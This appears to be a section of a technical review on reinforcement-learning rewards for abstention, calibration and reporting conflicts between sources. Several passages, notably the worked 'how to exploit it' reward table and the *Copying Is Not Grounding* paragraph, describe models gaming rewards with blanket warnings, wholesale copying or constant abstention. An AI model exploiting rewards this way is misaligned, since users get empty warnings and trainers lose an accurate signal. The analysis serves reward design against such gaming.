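In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

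Right-or-wrong grading is especially bad for abstention because it gives "I don't know" the same low score as a wrong answer, so training doesn't favor the honest response. In *TruthRL* (2025), this kind of reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. A three-way reward, which gives an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, preserved abstention.

The three-way reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by teaching a model to abstain too often. If a question is hard, a model's five attempts might be four wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention scores above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. *KARL* (2026) found that this can lead a model to abstain on every question early in training. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the model can't learn to stop. Whether this happens probably depends on how often the model is right at the start, because right answers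 score higher than abstentions.

The gains can be large with suitable settings. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded right answers and admissions of uncertainty equally. Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. However, it answered somewhat fewer questions correctly overall.

*ReCon*, published in November 2026, applied reinforcement learning to conflicts between documents and between documents and a model's learned knowledge. The reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, so reporting a conflict added nothing to the reward. The table shows scores out of 100 for how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the reference answers.

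| Order of training | Source conflicts | Memory conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both types together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Source conflicts, then memory conflicts | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Memory conflicts, then source conflicts | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| *ReCon* | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Models trained on one type and then the other got better at the second but worse at the first. Training on both together avoided the worst declines, but the type with the stronger training signal can still dominate. *ReCon* measures the strength of the signal from each type. When one type falls behind, the method returns to questions of that type on which every attempt failed. It picks a failed attempt, finds a point where the model's uncertainty jumped, and has the model try again from there. A program that trains models to report conflicts will probably need a similar check, or the easy conflicts could dominate the hard ones.

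*StepGap* (2026) included a small bonus, 0.05, for contradictions that an automatic checker detected. At first, the bonus led the model to produce more contradictions. Later the rate fell because the model learned to avoid claims that the evidence contradicted. That was good for its task, and the full reward scheme, including the bonus, raised average accuracy from 29.8% to 35.4%. But a model can't remove a contradiction between two of a user's documents by writing more carefully, so a drop in its reports of such contradictions during training would mean it had stopped mentioning them.

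### Rewarding calibration alone

Another option is to reward honest probabilities and hope that good handling of conflicts follows. A **proper scoring rule** is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best average result to a forecaster who states their true probability. One example is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30, so hedging and bluffing both increase the penalty.

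In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues used proper scoring rules to train three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on biology. The models read up to 16 experimental results and estimated the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Two versions wrote the probability in words, one with reasoning first and one without. The third, a classifier, produced the number directly through an added output layer.

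The researchers then tested how the models combined opposed evidence. They took a result that supported the hypothesis and created a mirror image that counted equally against it. They measured how far each result shifted the model's odds alone, and how far the two shifted them together. If the results are independent, the combined shift should equal the sum of the separate shifts on a logarithmic scale. The shifts are measured in decibans, where 10 decibans is a tenfold change in the odds. The table gives each model's average departure from the correct sum.

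| Model | Training for this task | Departure, in decibans | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0.26 | 1.06 times |
| Qwen3, direct answer | Brier score | 0.94 | 1.24 times |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | Brier score | 0.98 | 1.25 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 1.55 | 1.43 times |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | None | 2.87 | 1.94 times |
| Qwen3 classifier | Log loss, another proper scoring rule | 4.16 | 2.6 times |
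| Qwen3, direct answer | None | 7.54 | 5.7 times |

The classifier made the best forecasts of any model in the study, with a Brier score of 0.177 (always saying 50% would score 0.25), but it combined opposed evidence worse than the other trained models and both frontier models. If two results should cancel out and leave a hypothesis at 50%, an error of 4.16 decibans would move it to about 72% or 28%. The classifier was also the most affected by whether a strong result came first.

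All three trained versions combined evidence better than the untrained model that answered directly, and the two trained on the Brier score were close to correct. These results therefore don't show that training on a proper scoring rule makes models worse at this. The classifier forecast best because it was better at ranking likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, although the other two trained versions were better calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol combined the evidence almost perfectly, but its forecasts were no better than always saying 50%. Because a model can forecast well without handling opposed evidence consistently, and the reverse, a developer has to test both.

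The test measures only consistency, because it compares each model's response to the pair with its responses to each result alone. A model that misjudged both results could still pass.

Training a model to be perfectly calibrated wouldn't teach it to report conflicts, so reporting needs its own reward. A model that gives each of two equally credible revenue figures a 50% chance gets the best available score, whether or not it tells the user that there are two figures. Calibration is still worth rewarding, because a model needs accurate probabilities to decide when to settle a conflict.

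### A sample reward and how to exploit it

A simple reward for each response might be:

reward = settlement + 0.5 × noticing − f × false alarm

- **Settlement** is 1 for the right figure, or for asking which to use when the evidence can't settle it. It is 0 for asking needlessly and −1 for a wrong or unjustified figure.
- **Noticing** is 1 if the response reports a real conflict, and 0 otherwise.
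- **False alarm** is 1 if the response reports a conflict where the evidence is consistent, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training set has 100 files, of which 60 are consistent, 20 have a resolvable conflict and 20 have an irresolvable one. When a model gives a figure, it is always right on consistent files and right on 16 of the 20 resolvable conflicts. A model that checks the evidence detects 80% of each kind of conflict and raises three false alarms. The table gives the total reward for five ways of behaving. In the last column, the penalty for a wrong or unjustified figure is 3 points instead of 1.

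| Behavior | No penalty for false alarms | False alarms cost 0.5 | False alarms cost 0.5, wrong figures cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a figure, never warns | 52 | 52 | 4 |
| Always gives a figure, always adds "the sources may conflict" | 72 | 42 | −6 |
| Always reports a conflict and asks which figure to use | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks the evidence and reports what it finds | 100 | 98.5 | 82.5 |
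| Checks the evidence, but adds a warning to every answer | 104 | 74 | 58 |

Without a penalty for false alarms, a model can raise its reward from 52 to 72 by adding the same warning about conflicting evidence to every answer. Even the careful model gains from this, because the warning covers the conflicts it missed. A penalty of 0.5 makes warning every time a losing strategy.

The penalty needed depends on how many of the training files have conflicts. A penalty above 0.33 is enough here, but it would have to be above 0.75 if 60% of the files had conflicts. The harsh penalty for wrong figures in the last column creates a different problem, because asking every time now scores higher than the silent model's original behavior. Asking every time is also much easier to learn than checking the evidence, so the model could get stuck doing that, as in *KARL*.

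Constant warnings would also remove information that readers can use. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) had models describe their own knowledge separately from what the documents supported. When a Qwen model described its knowledge with confidence, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% when it wrote something like "not sure". If it had written "not sure" every time, readers could have inferred only its overall accuracy of about 62%.

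A further safeguard is to reward the model for noticing a contradiction only when its response gives both figures and their locations, so that a vague warning earns no reward. The model might still present every difference in units as a conflict, so the consistent files need plenty of harmless differences. Because a grader assigns the reward, any mistake it makes regularly will give the model a new way to earn points.

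Models do find such shortcuts. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for answers that its sources supported. It learned to copy sentences from the sources and almost stopped writing its own. Two common defenses only replaced one shortcut with another. The paper proposes giving credit to individual sentences instead of the whole answer. The same idea would help here, because a response that reports one real conflict and invents another should earn credit only for the sentence about the real one.

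The reward has to keep scoring whether a model settles a conflict correctly, as well as whether it notices one. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt answers they would reject if asked to check them, so a model could learn to mention a conflict and still use the wrong figure.

Reinforcement learning may also be hard to start, because it can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes. On the spreadsheet conflicts, fewer than 1% of answers earned any credit. At a rate of 1%, five attempts at a question would include a report only about 5% of the time, so about 95% of questions would teach the model nothing about reporting. Developers could first fine-tune the model on good examples, or use warning prompts during training and remove them later. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on abstention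 first can help a model recognize when to abstain, if researchers apply it carefully.

### Do the gains carry over to new conflicts?

The effects of training carry over best when the new conflicts closely resemble the training examples. After training on all three sets of documents, Li and colleagues' model abstained almost perfectly when a different search program supplied the documents. But it answered 83% of the questions when the documents contained only part of the evidence, and 76.5% when insufficient evidence was worded in an unfamiliar way. The model had learned to recognize a failed search but not to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

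*ReCon* transferred somewhat better. After training on one collection of conflicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.7 on RAMDocs, compared with 53.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. But these scores measure how well the model chose answers, so they don't show whether reporting contradictions would transfer.

The biology study suggests that training may transfer only partly to new fields. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on a third. It kept between 26% and 70% of its performance, depending on the field. Its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The study may also overstate how well the scale transfers, because half the hypotheses in every field were true.

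Training on conflicts could fail in the same way. A model might learn how often to report a conflict without learning to find conflicts in unfamiliar material. To check, researchers could train a model on conflicting dates in news articles, then test it on duplicate spreadsheet records that include some harmless differences. If it reports more conflicts but its false alarms rise just as much, it has only learned to warn more often. If it gets better at telling real conflicts from harmless differences, that would suggest much more strongly that it had learned to compare the evidence.
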